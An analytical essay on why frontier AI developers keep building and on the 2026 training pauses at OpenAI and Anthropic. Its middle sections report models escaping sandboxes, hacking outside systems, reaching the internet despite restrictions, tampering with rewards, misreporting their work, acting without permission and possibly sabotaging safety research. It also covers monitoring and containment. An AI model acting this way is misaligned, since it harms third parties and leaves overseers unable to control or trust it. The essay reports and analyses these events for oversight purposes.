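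thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an early count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, while staff of SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, were conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

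The petition is good evidence that many insiders think their companies continue because of competition. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that their own employer has signed contracts it can't afford to break. Many signers presumably also own shares in their company, and a joint slowdown would threaten their value less than a pause by that company alone.

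On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also told developers to work together on pacing. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. It did not commit to limiting its rate of progress alone, which Amodei said would require coordination and, for some measures, government support. He argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing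 commercial advantage". As the competition view predicts, Anthropic was willing to act alone on the step that would least weaken its position against rivals.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward". In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

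Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that the proposed rules would protect large companies from newcomers. A slowdown that froze the companies in their current order would benefit the leader, so Anthropic's support reveals little about its motives. Musk's support is more surprising because his company was behind. It counts somewhat against the idea that laggards would refuse a joint pause, but he gave it in a three-word social media post that did not commit him to anything.

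Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. An agreement among American companies to slow down would therefore still let each of them cite competition from China as a reason to continue.

### The antitrust suit

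On September 18, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to the executives' statements of September 12 and cite the July petition as an earlier sign of it.

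The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself, and they argue that companies can act responsibly in a competitive market. This is nearly the reverse of the collective-action argument, which holds that competition prevents each company from acting responsibly. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, private companies may stop only on their own, which they won't do if the collective-action argument is correct.

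Amodei anticipated this problem and, in his essay, asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on shared confidence in safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* They may have had different activities in mind, since companies can publish safety standards without agreeing on how fast to build.

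If developers never slow down together, they could blame antitrust law, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether that was the reason. But developers can still lobby for a law that slows everyone. Amodei has called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. A developer that blamed competition while fighting such a law would be hard to believe.

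### When past spending is a good reason to continue

Competition and expected profit could explain why developers continue, even though companies often appear to care about what they have already invested. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that considering past investment is rational in a broad range of situations. It can carry information, affect a reputation, or limit the money and time left for anything else.

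The amount a developer has already spent can be relevant both to continuing and to giving up, because it affects what the developer knows and how much more it must spend to learn whether a method works. Suppose a new training method has a 50 percent chance of working once a developer has spent $10 billion on it, and otherwise will never work. Before spending anything, the developer should go ahead only if success would be worth more than $20 billion. After spending $9 billion, it still doesn't know whether the method works, but finding out would take only $1 billion more, so it should continue if success would be worth more than $2 billion. If it has spent the full $10 billion without success, it should stop.

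People can also use past spending to judge a project when they have forgotten the reasons for it. *Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that sunk-cost effects originate in limited memory, and reports an experiment that gives this some support. A manager who inherits a $5 billion project may not know why it began, but can infer that someone once expected it to repay at least that much. This is a reasonable guess if the predecessor was competent and circumstances haven't changed, but in AI they change quickly.

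Abandoning a half-built data center may hurt a developer's reputation. Suppliers might demand stricter terms next time, or researchers might hesitate to join its long projects. Continuing could then be worthwhile even if the project itself loses money.

Limited funds can have a similar effect, since a company that has spent most of its money on one technical approach may be unable to afford another. This hardly applied to Anthropic in 2026, which still had most of the cash it had raised. Time was probably scarcer than money. Competition can make an earlier choice hard to reverse, because a company whose rival is six months behind would lose its lead if it switched to an approach that takes two years to develop.

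Some apparent sunk-cost effects may be responses to competitors. In experiments by Offerman and Potters (2006), competing sellers who had paid to enter a market passed part of that cost on in their prices, but monopolists did not.

McAfee and colleagues argue that a company can take past investment into account without making a mistake, which weakens the case for bias. Their argument doesn't show that the past is irrelevant, because having a reputation that stopping would damage is itself a form of lock-in.

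### Two questions that separate the explanations

We could distinguish the explanations better by asking what would make a developer stop. Would it stop if every rival stopped? Would it stop if its suppliers let it cancel every contract without penalty? In their simplest forms, the explanations predict these answers:

| What keeps the developer going | Stops if every rival stops? | Stops if it can cancel its contracts freely? |
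|---|---|---|
| Fear of rivals | Yes | No |
| Contracts | No | Yes |
| Expected profit | No | No |
| Organizational identity | No | No |
| Attachment to a written plan | No | No |

The questions separate competition from contracts, but they can't distinguish a company that continues for profit from one that continues because of its identity or its plan. To tell these motives apart, we would need to see what happens when the business stops looking profitable. Investor expectations are also hard to place in the table, because shareholders who mainly fear losing sales to rivals might accept a joint pause, while those who invested expecting rapid growth might not.

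Competition may explain Anthropic's speed better than it explains why Anthropic builds AI at all. Anthropic's argument for building favors slowing down if everyone else does, but in November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a general pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every rival stopped. Taken at his word, he would slow down with the others but wouldn't stop.

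We can't take such answers entirely at face value, because a developer risks nothing by promising to stop if everyone else does while nobody expects that to happen. Developers would also have trouble knowing that their rivals had stopped. The New Indian Express notes that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Amodei's embedded evaluators are partly meant to solve this problem.

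Anthropic's behavior is partial evidence that its contracts did not lock it in. In the autumn of 2026 it enlarged its largely cancellable deals with SpaceX and bought extra short-term capacity at high prices. A company that kept its compute only because leaving was expensive would have cut back where it could. Anthropic evidently wanted more compute, whether to stay ahead of rivals or because it expected to profit. But demand was strong at the time, and cancellation penalties might matter much more in a downturn.

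OpenAI's pause of some of its training in 2026 is also hard to explain under the strictest version of the competition view. If continuing were always better whatever rivals did, no developer would ever pause alone. A short pause may do little harm to a company's competitive position, or a company may come to fear its own model more than falling behind.

### How competition and capital reinforce each other

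Defenders of the lock-in view can reply that developers signed such large contracts because of rivalry. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that if there were only one AI company in the world, it would build data centers slowly. It would study how the cooling systems perform and avoid committing to several years of construction at once, because designs will change. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't wait, since each expects the others to take the available land, power and labor. The essay is about companies that own data centers, but developers that rent from them face a similar shortage.

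Contracts signed because of competition can then sharpen it. Suppose a new model would bring a developer $6 billion in new sales and, as long as rivals keep improving, protect another $8 billion of existing sales. The compute costs $10 billion, and managers value the danger at $3 billion. Compared with stopping and leaving the chips idle, training the model is worth, in billions of dollars:

| | Company owes the compute bill anyway | Company can cancel the compute |
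|---|---|---|
| Rivals continue | +11 | +1 |
| Rivals stop | +3 | −7 |

A developer might stop only if its rivals stopped and it could also cancel its compute commitments. If asked whether either change alone would make it stop, it would truthfully say no, and so would a company attached to its identity. To tell the two apart, we would also need to ask whether it would stop if both changes happened.

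This example depends on the chips having no other use. If the company could earn more than $3 billion by using them to serve customers, it would stop training once its rivals did, whether or not it could cancel. Anthropic had such customers waiting in 2026, so its contracts would probably be a much smaller obstacle to a joint pause in training than to an agreement that also limited sales.

In the worst case, contracts could remove the developers' interest in an agreement. In the original payoff table, A and B each score 3 from a joint pause and 1 from a race. If pausing left each developer with idle capacity that lowered its score by 2.5, a joint pause would give each only 0.5, less than a race. Both would then refuse even a perfectly enforceable agreement that they would have welcomed before signing their contracts.

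Capital still matters, even though competition may well have come first. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers if the race ended next year. Governments might also hesitate to slow an industry that so many people have invested in. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI. The longer developers wait for an agreement, the more contracts they are likely to sign before one is offered.

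## What happened when developers paused or cut back

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in 2026, without any agreement between them and while both were preparing to go public. Their models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during training and testing, which alarmed people across the industry. The voluntary pauses show that contracts and fear of rivals do not hold developers completely in place. But most of the pauses covered only some kinds of training, and the companies apparently kept selling to customers throughout. The US government caused the only real interruption to sales.

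| Developer and month | What stopped | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments, most new product features | About a month for the environments | Existing products |
| Anthropic, June | Access to its two most advanced models, on government orders | June 12 to July 1 | Its other models |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, its largest planned run | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, customer products |
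| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments, some security tests | Several weeks | Other training, customer products |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Apparently customer products |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next frontier training run | At least six weeks | Customer products |

Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Developers call a set of tasks, together with the system that scores them, an environment. A badly built environment can teach a model to cheat, because cheating is sometimes an easier way to earn the reward than doing the task.

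### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work in July, when it cut off staff access to an unreleased model while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, acknowledging that this somewhat reduced the company's own acceleration. After its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face later that month, OpenAI stopped any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these runs one at a time to decide which could safely restart.

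OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced the next and best-known pause, two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave no start date. It first wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs and gather more evidence that they were aligned, meaning that they acted as intended and accepted human oversight.

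Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products and other research continued during the pause. According to Forlini, who presumably doesn't count July's restriction on staff use, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

### How much the written threshold mattered

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, may have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model crosses this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework's stopping rule, which seemed to apply, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

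OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold but let others continue because they already met its new security requirements. Whether this complied with the rule depends on how one reads it. The rule requires OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards, which is much easier than building them, and the company could argue that its new requirements were enough. It could also point out that it had found only that Astra might have crossed the threshold.

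The dates also suggest that the rule didn't start the pause. OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense on August 18. If they were already over, the pause began by August 4, at least three days before the determination about Astra. Early test results might have prompted the pause, since OpenAI cited preliminary evidence about Astra alongside the Hugging Face incident. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, but the incident clearly made them more urgent.

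No outsider had the power to enforce the threshold. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations that the company's top management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on the same day as the pause that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

Even so, the OpenAI case is better evidence for written thresholds than the history of Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause before using it, but OpenAI took at least some of the steps its rule called for before it began to change the rule. OpenAI may have found this easier because it expected the interruption to be short, and a company has less reason to avoid admitting that a model is dangerous if doing so will delay work by two weeks rather than two years.

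The threshold didn't keep Astra off the market for long. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI still planned to release it eventually, and by September 11, about five weeks after the determination, OpenAI had done so. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI did this to save computing capacity for existing subscribers. OpenAI therefore turned away customers that month because it had too little compute, not because it had paused.

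### The September pause and its failed assumption

On September 20, a model in training reached the public internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It explained, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). The company had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

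A safety case has to state its assumptions, so an event that contradicts one can show that the argument no longer holds. OpenAI had argued that training was acceptably safe partly because the model couldn't get online. Once a model got online, OpenAI could no longer rely on that argument for its other runs, whether or not the incident did any harm. That is a good reason to stop work well beyond the run that went wrong.

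The assumption was also easier to check than the Critical threshold. People can disagree about whether a model could break into "many" well-protected systems, but whether it reached the internet has a clear answer. A company under pressure to continue therefore has less room to interpret the evidence in its own favor. This advantage is limited to assumptions that someone can observe failing. An assumption that the model has no hidden goals would be much harder to test.

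It isn't clear that OpenAI needed a safety case to make this decision. It had stopped many research runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and its account of that earlier decision doesn't mention a safety case. A manager with no document might have concluded that a hole in one system could exist in others. The safety case probably helped OpenAI explain why the pause had to be broad, but we can't say that the company would otherwise have kept training.

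OpenAI also required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its defenses further before restarting. During those tests, its own AI agents found more weaknesses, including ways to escape their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed these and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It permanently stopped training the model involved in the incident. OpenAI probably served customers throughout, since the reports mention no interruption and it described only training and internal use as restarting.

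Outsiders had limited ways to check whether OpenAI was ready to restart. The company disclosed on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

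OpenAI had made pausing more routine before the September incident. Under a procedure it announced on August 18, if its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so stopping is the default. In Brockner, Shaw and Rubin's spending game, people also spent less when they had to choose actively to keep going. The teams can stop an individual run without first persuading the chief executive to slow the whole company down.

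In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi explains that for larger decisions, OpenAI has proposed that a research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the safety case for a training run. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration, since nobody yet knows how to make them as reliable for AI as they are in aviation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow its releases.

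### Anthropic's less visible pauses

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that for several weeks the company had stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It had also paused outside security tests of those models and, briefly, its own. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of publication, but some high-risk environments remained off until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

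Anthropic's pause followed incidents that it reported on July 30 and that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. The pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August, so it was probably under way when Anthropic said that no pause was required. The pause and the statement are compatible if Anthropic meant only that it didn't need to stop developing its best models altogether.

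This weakens the contrast between the two companies that summer. Both paused some reinforcement learning for a few weeks, and they differed more in how they described the pauses than in what they did. In mid-August, the difference in publicity made OpenAI seem willing to stop and Anthropic seem too confident in its safeguards to do the same, which invited explanations based on the companies' identities.

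Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year. In February it noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. The company threw away three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned to do this. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

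That spring, Anthropic also put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards. Product teams stopped most work on new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This was a large diversion of staff for a company with impatient customers, and its security team started it months before the July incidents became public.

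These cases suggest that developers interrupt their work more often than a count of announced pauses would show. They also make interruptions harder to use as evidence, because companies choose which ones to describe and when. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted companies to slow down in a predictable and verifiable way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes him objecting to "just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

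Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next frontier training run by at least six weeks is better evidence of how investors react. The company disclosed the delay in its S-1, so buyers could take it into account before the shares began trading. They still bought a record amount of stock, and the price rose on the first day. Investors can evidently accept a delay of this length, at least from a company that is growing quickly and expects to resume in January.

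### Models that customers did not get

OpenAI went further in late September, when it canceled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

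The cancellation is some evidence against a strict version of the competition view. According to thezvi, Anthropic had a clear lead at the time, so OpenAI gave up a chance to catch up. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because customers don't want a model that misleads them about its work. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. OpenAI lost little of its investment, since it hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later releases.

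Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

A withdrawal tests the financial argument more directly than a training pause does. As the worked example on idle compute showed, a company can move chips from training to serving customers, but if it loses those customers, it still has to pay its suppliers. Anthropic withstood this withdrawal easily, and its revenue still grew by 144 percent that quarter. However, the withdrawal covered only the last 19 days of the quarter, and Anthropic had other models to sell. Because the government forced the withdrawal, it is also not evidence of whether Anthropic would have withdrawn the models voluntarily.

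At the end of September, Florida's attorney general sought a broader order against OpenAI, asking a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". That reply is what we would expect if the competition view were right, though a company might say the same to avoid any restriction that looked likely to be imposed.

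### What the pauses cost

Neither company has published a full account of what its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is tiny compared with the company's infrastructure plans. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the value of the delayed research.

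The new safeguards may end up costing more than the pauses themselves. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it watches. A company with a fixed amount of compute would then be able to do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 percent, as much of this work. Over a year, it would lose as much as if it had stopped for nearly nine weeks:

52 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 8.7 weeks

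This probably overstates the effect on training, which also uses compute to update the model, and the overhead varies widely between tasks. It still suggests that OpenAI accepted a lasting slowdown with several times the effect of its two-week pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company doesn't intend to bill customers for the overhead. A developer's willingness to train more slowly may therefore show up in its safeguards even if it never announces another pause.

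Under its contracts, Anthropic owes about $1.3 billion a week in compute and lease payments for the year from October, or roughly $8 billion over a six-week delay. It would owe this money without the delay too. Its loss from the delay is the difference between what it would have earned or learned from the new run and what it gained by using the chips for other work, plus any sales it misses by having the new model later.

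### Data-center plans that changed

Some of OpenAI's largest financial plans also proved adjustable. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company built new data centers. In February 2026, Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a broader funding round. Altman had spoken in late 2025 of about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over eight years. By February, CNBC reported, OpenAI was telling investors that it expected to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the reduction may be smaller than it looks.

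These changes show that the headline totals included a lot of money that nobody yet had to pay. Nvidia and OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent for the $100 billion, and spending targets are not binding, so the changes don't show that developers can easily break binding contracts. Anthropic's SpaceX deals are contracts, though largely cancellable ones, and Anthropic has chosen to enlarge them.

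OpenAI's plans also changed for financial reasons. A company that cuts spending because money is short shows that it can respond to its investors, which few people doubted. It would be stronger evidence about lock-in if a developer decided to build AI more slowly and therefore canceled capacity it could afford. None of the pauses in 2026 is known to have led to such a cancellation.

### Why weeks tell us little about months

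Developers release models so often that a pause of a few weeks may set them back by less than one release. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, an 11-day pause delays the next model by less than half a release cycle, while a developer that paused for six months would miss about six cycles. Customers who would wait two weeks for a better model might well switch to a rival if they had to wait six months, so a developer's losses could grow much faster than the length of the pause.

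A long pause would also be a harder test of the contracts, because a developer that lost customers to newer models might have no good use for the chips it had stopped using for training.

The pauses count against the strongest claims about contracts and competition, but they don't help us choose between the weaker versions. The two-question test that separates fear of rivals from pressure from contracts is about what would make a developer stop permanently, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close to stopping permanently.

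Both companies also kept their basic technical approach. Both traced part of their models' bad behavior to reinforcement learning. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The company concluded that a lot of successful cheating during training can make a model willing to take harmful actions to complete its tasks.

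Anthropic responded by improving its environments, and OpenAI mainly added monitoring and containment, though it also worked on its reward methods. Both then resumed reinforcement learning. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, says OpenAI's default position is that its reinforcement learning must occur and that it will try to minimize incidents. He thinks the company should have to guarantee, before it trains this way, that it won't interfere with other people's systems.

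Mowshowitz has a similar worry about OpenAI's safety strategy. He welcomed its decision to take the misbehaving model offline in July, but argued that catching each escape attempt won't work indefinitely if the models remain inclined to escape, and that repeatedly patching the latest problem lets the underlying one grow. The patching could reflect plan continuation bias, where each repair makes it easier to continue with a failing method. It could also be ordinary engineering, since Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to think that better environments address a cause of the problem and not only its symptoms. To tell which it is, we would need to see what the companies do if models keep misbehaving after the repairs.

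## Whether an unwritten plan removes commitment or hides it

Outsiders could more easily tell sensible repairs from attachment to a failing method if developers wrote down what they expected the repairs to achieve. If OpenAI had predicted how many escape attempts its models would make after its fixes, and then published the count, anyone could compare the two. Critics of unwritten plans think developers avoid such checks by leaving their plans vague. In their view, a developer without a written plan is about as committed as any other, but outsiders can't see what it is committed to.

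### The plan in the budget

Suppose a developer says it has no fixed plan for making superintelligence safe and will follow the evidence. It employs 100 safety researchers, and 70 of them build AI systems meant to do safety research. It has rented computers for those systems for four years, and it mostly hires people who know how to train large models. This company is betting that AI will do most of the alignment work. If the bet failed, it would have to retrain dozens of people and find another use for the computers, just as it would if the plan were written down.

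Research on management supports this way of identifying a plan. In *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, Mintzberg and Waters (1985) placed real strategies on a continuum from deliberate ones, which an organization intends and then carries out, to emergent ones, which take shape without anyone having intended them. In *Tracking Strategies*, Mintzberg defines the strategy an organization has pursued as "a pattern in a stream of actions", and he used this definition to follow organizations over decades, in one case over a century and a half. Intel's managers had already moved factory capacity out of memory chips while the company still officially identified itself with them, so someone studying its production schedule would have understood its strategy better than someone reading its official statements.

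A pattern alone doesn't show concealment, though. Managers can hide a plan only if they have one, and the 70 researchers may have ended up on one bet through many separate hiring decisions. The managers might be surprised by the total. In that case, writing the plan down would inform them as well as outsiders, and it would be unfair to accuse them of hiding it.

Spending also reveals little of what critics want to know. A company convinced that AI can do alignment research could have the same budget as one trying the idea for a year. Outsiders who saw the staffing figures could guess which approach the company was betting on, but not what result would make it give up that approach.

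Investors usually don't see the staffing figures. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of compute spending, drawn from Anthropic's S-1, groups training, research and the company's own use of Claude together. Investors can therefore use it to estimate what Anthropic spends on serving customers, but not what it spends on safety. They know far more about its contract with Amazon. So the concealment argument is weak for the commitment to keep building AI, which anyone can read about in the prospectus, and much stronger for the choice of safety strategy.

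### What a developer gains by not writing

Some unwritten strategies are easier to change. Mintzberg and Waters call a strategy entrepreneurial if it comes from one leader's personal vision, which the leader can revise without consulting anyone. A chief executive who decided that AI couldn't do alignment research could start reassigning staff the next day. But Mintzberg and Waters also describe ideological strategies, which the members of an organization share as a collective vision and which are hard to change. A safety strategy that most of the staff joined the company to pursue would be closer to this kind, even if nobody had written it down.

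A published plan also puts the developer's reputation at stake. Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest that having an audience makes people stick to what they wrote, and a developer's audience includes regulators, journalists and its investors. Anthropic took a year to revise its scaling policy, and some critics still see the revision as a broken promise.

Publishing a plan creates legal exposure too. If a company breaks a precise public promise, plaintiffs can cite it in a lawsuit, whereas an intention that managers discussed in a meeting is much harder to prove. A published plan could also help competitors, especially if it covers the bet on AI doing alignment research, because a system that can automate safety research can probably automate much of the work of making models more capable.

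These are good reasons for a company to be careful about what it publishes, but they mostly concern what it loses by abandoning a public position. Staying silent doesn't make the 70 researchers any easier to move. It also lets a developer drop a safety method that works but costs too much as quietly as one that has failed.

### Four ways to make the same bet

The effect of writing a plan down is easier to see if the strategy stays the same and only the documents differ. Suppose the developer expects AI to do most of its alignment research, with people checking the results. At the start, the checkers find serious errors in 10 of every 100 results, and a year later in 30 of every 100.

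| What the developer has | Who could notice the failure | What changing course would cost |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | The checkers, though nobody has decided how many errors are too many | Moving staff and computers |
| A private plan | Any employee who has read it and sees the results | Moving staff and computers, and winning over the executives who approved the plan |
| A published plan without stopping rules | Employees; outsiders can challenge its assumptions but can't see the error rate | The same internal costs as a private plan, plus a public reversal |
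| A published plan with stopping rules and outside review | Employees and reviewers, who know the limit and can see the error rate | Moving staff and computers, and an explanation that the plan already contains |

With no plan, the errors might never lead to a decision. The error rate could rise from 10 to 15 to 22 to 30, and each checker might see only a few bad results and assume some errors are normal. Nobody has the job of asking whether the whole approach still makes sense.

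A written plan that is kept private lets employees challenge managers when its assumptions fail. If the plan assumes that people will catch bad research, an employee can show managers how often people miss it and quote the managers' own reasoning. If the managers ignore this, the employee can stay quiet, resign or leak the plan. Unless the plan leaks, people outside the company will not know that anything has gone wrong.

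Once the developer publishes the plan, other researchers can attack the bet before it fails. They might argue that people can't reliably grade research they couldn't have done themselves, or that a model might hold back. Anthropic takes the second possibility seriously. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, reproduces the company's list of eight ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, with deliberately poor work on safety research at the top.

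Without the error rate, however, these critics can only say that the method might fail. The developer has staked its reputation on the method and can keep announcing that everything is on track. Defenders of unwritten plans have most reason to fear this arrangement, because it makes changing course harder but gives outsiders little power to show that a change is needed.

Under one possible stopping rule, the developer would stop relying on AI research and publish its reasons if checkers found serious errors in more than 20% of results for two months. An outside reviewer would check a sample of the results. Changing course would then mean keeping a promise, and the experiments on escalation suggest that people give up more easily when they have set a limit beforehand.

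The rule could still be a bad one. The errors might have risen because the AI had moved on to harder problems, and 30 errors in 100 could then be a good result. The developer would want to change the limit just when doing so looked most self-serving. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, expects that if a model technically crossed a developer's threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He would prefer developers to respect the threshold even then, and to need much better reasons for changing a rule that is about to apply. A reviewer with access to the results could at least judge whether the developer's excuse was true.

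Outside review matters for this bet because AI would produce the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts consider whether the models have manipulated key evidence.

### When publication is worth its cost

Defenders and critics of unwritten plans could agree about all four cases and still disagree about publishing. Suppose the bet has already failed and continuing with it would cost the developer 10. Switching costs 1 if the plan is unwritten and 3 if it is public. With an unwritten plan, the developer has a 40 percent chance of noticing the failure in time. Its expected loss is

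0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

If the developer publishes the plan and has a chance q of noticing, its expected loss is

(1 − q) × 10 + q × 3 = 10 − 7q

This is smaller than 6.4 when q is above about 0.51, so publishing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of noticing from 40 percent to more than about 51 percent. Outside reviewers who can see the results might well raise it that much, but critics who can read only the assumptions might not.

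If a failed safety strategy would cause the world a loss of 100, the expected loss is 60.4 with an unwritten plan and 100 − 97q with a published one. For everyone other than the developer, publishing is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of noticing the failure from 40 percent to just 41 percent. A developer could sensibly decide against publishing a plan even though the public, which would bear most of the harm, has good reason to want it published.

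This calculation assumes that a developer always switches when it notices the failure. If managers would carry on to avoid the embarrassment of a public reversal, publishing the plan could make matters worse, as defenders of unwritten plans suspect.

### What reviewers find in published plans

Developers publish much more about their models than about how they would keep control of superintelligence. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The top three companies received these grades in three of the six categories:

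| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

The other six companies all got an F for existential safety on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. The panel thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without top executives' agreement. One panelist, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous".

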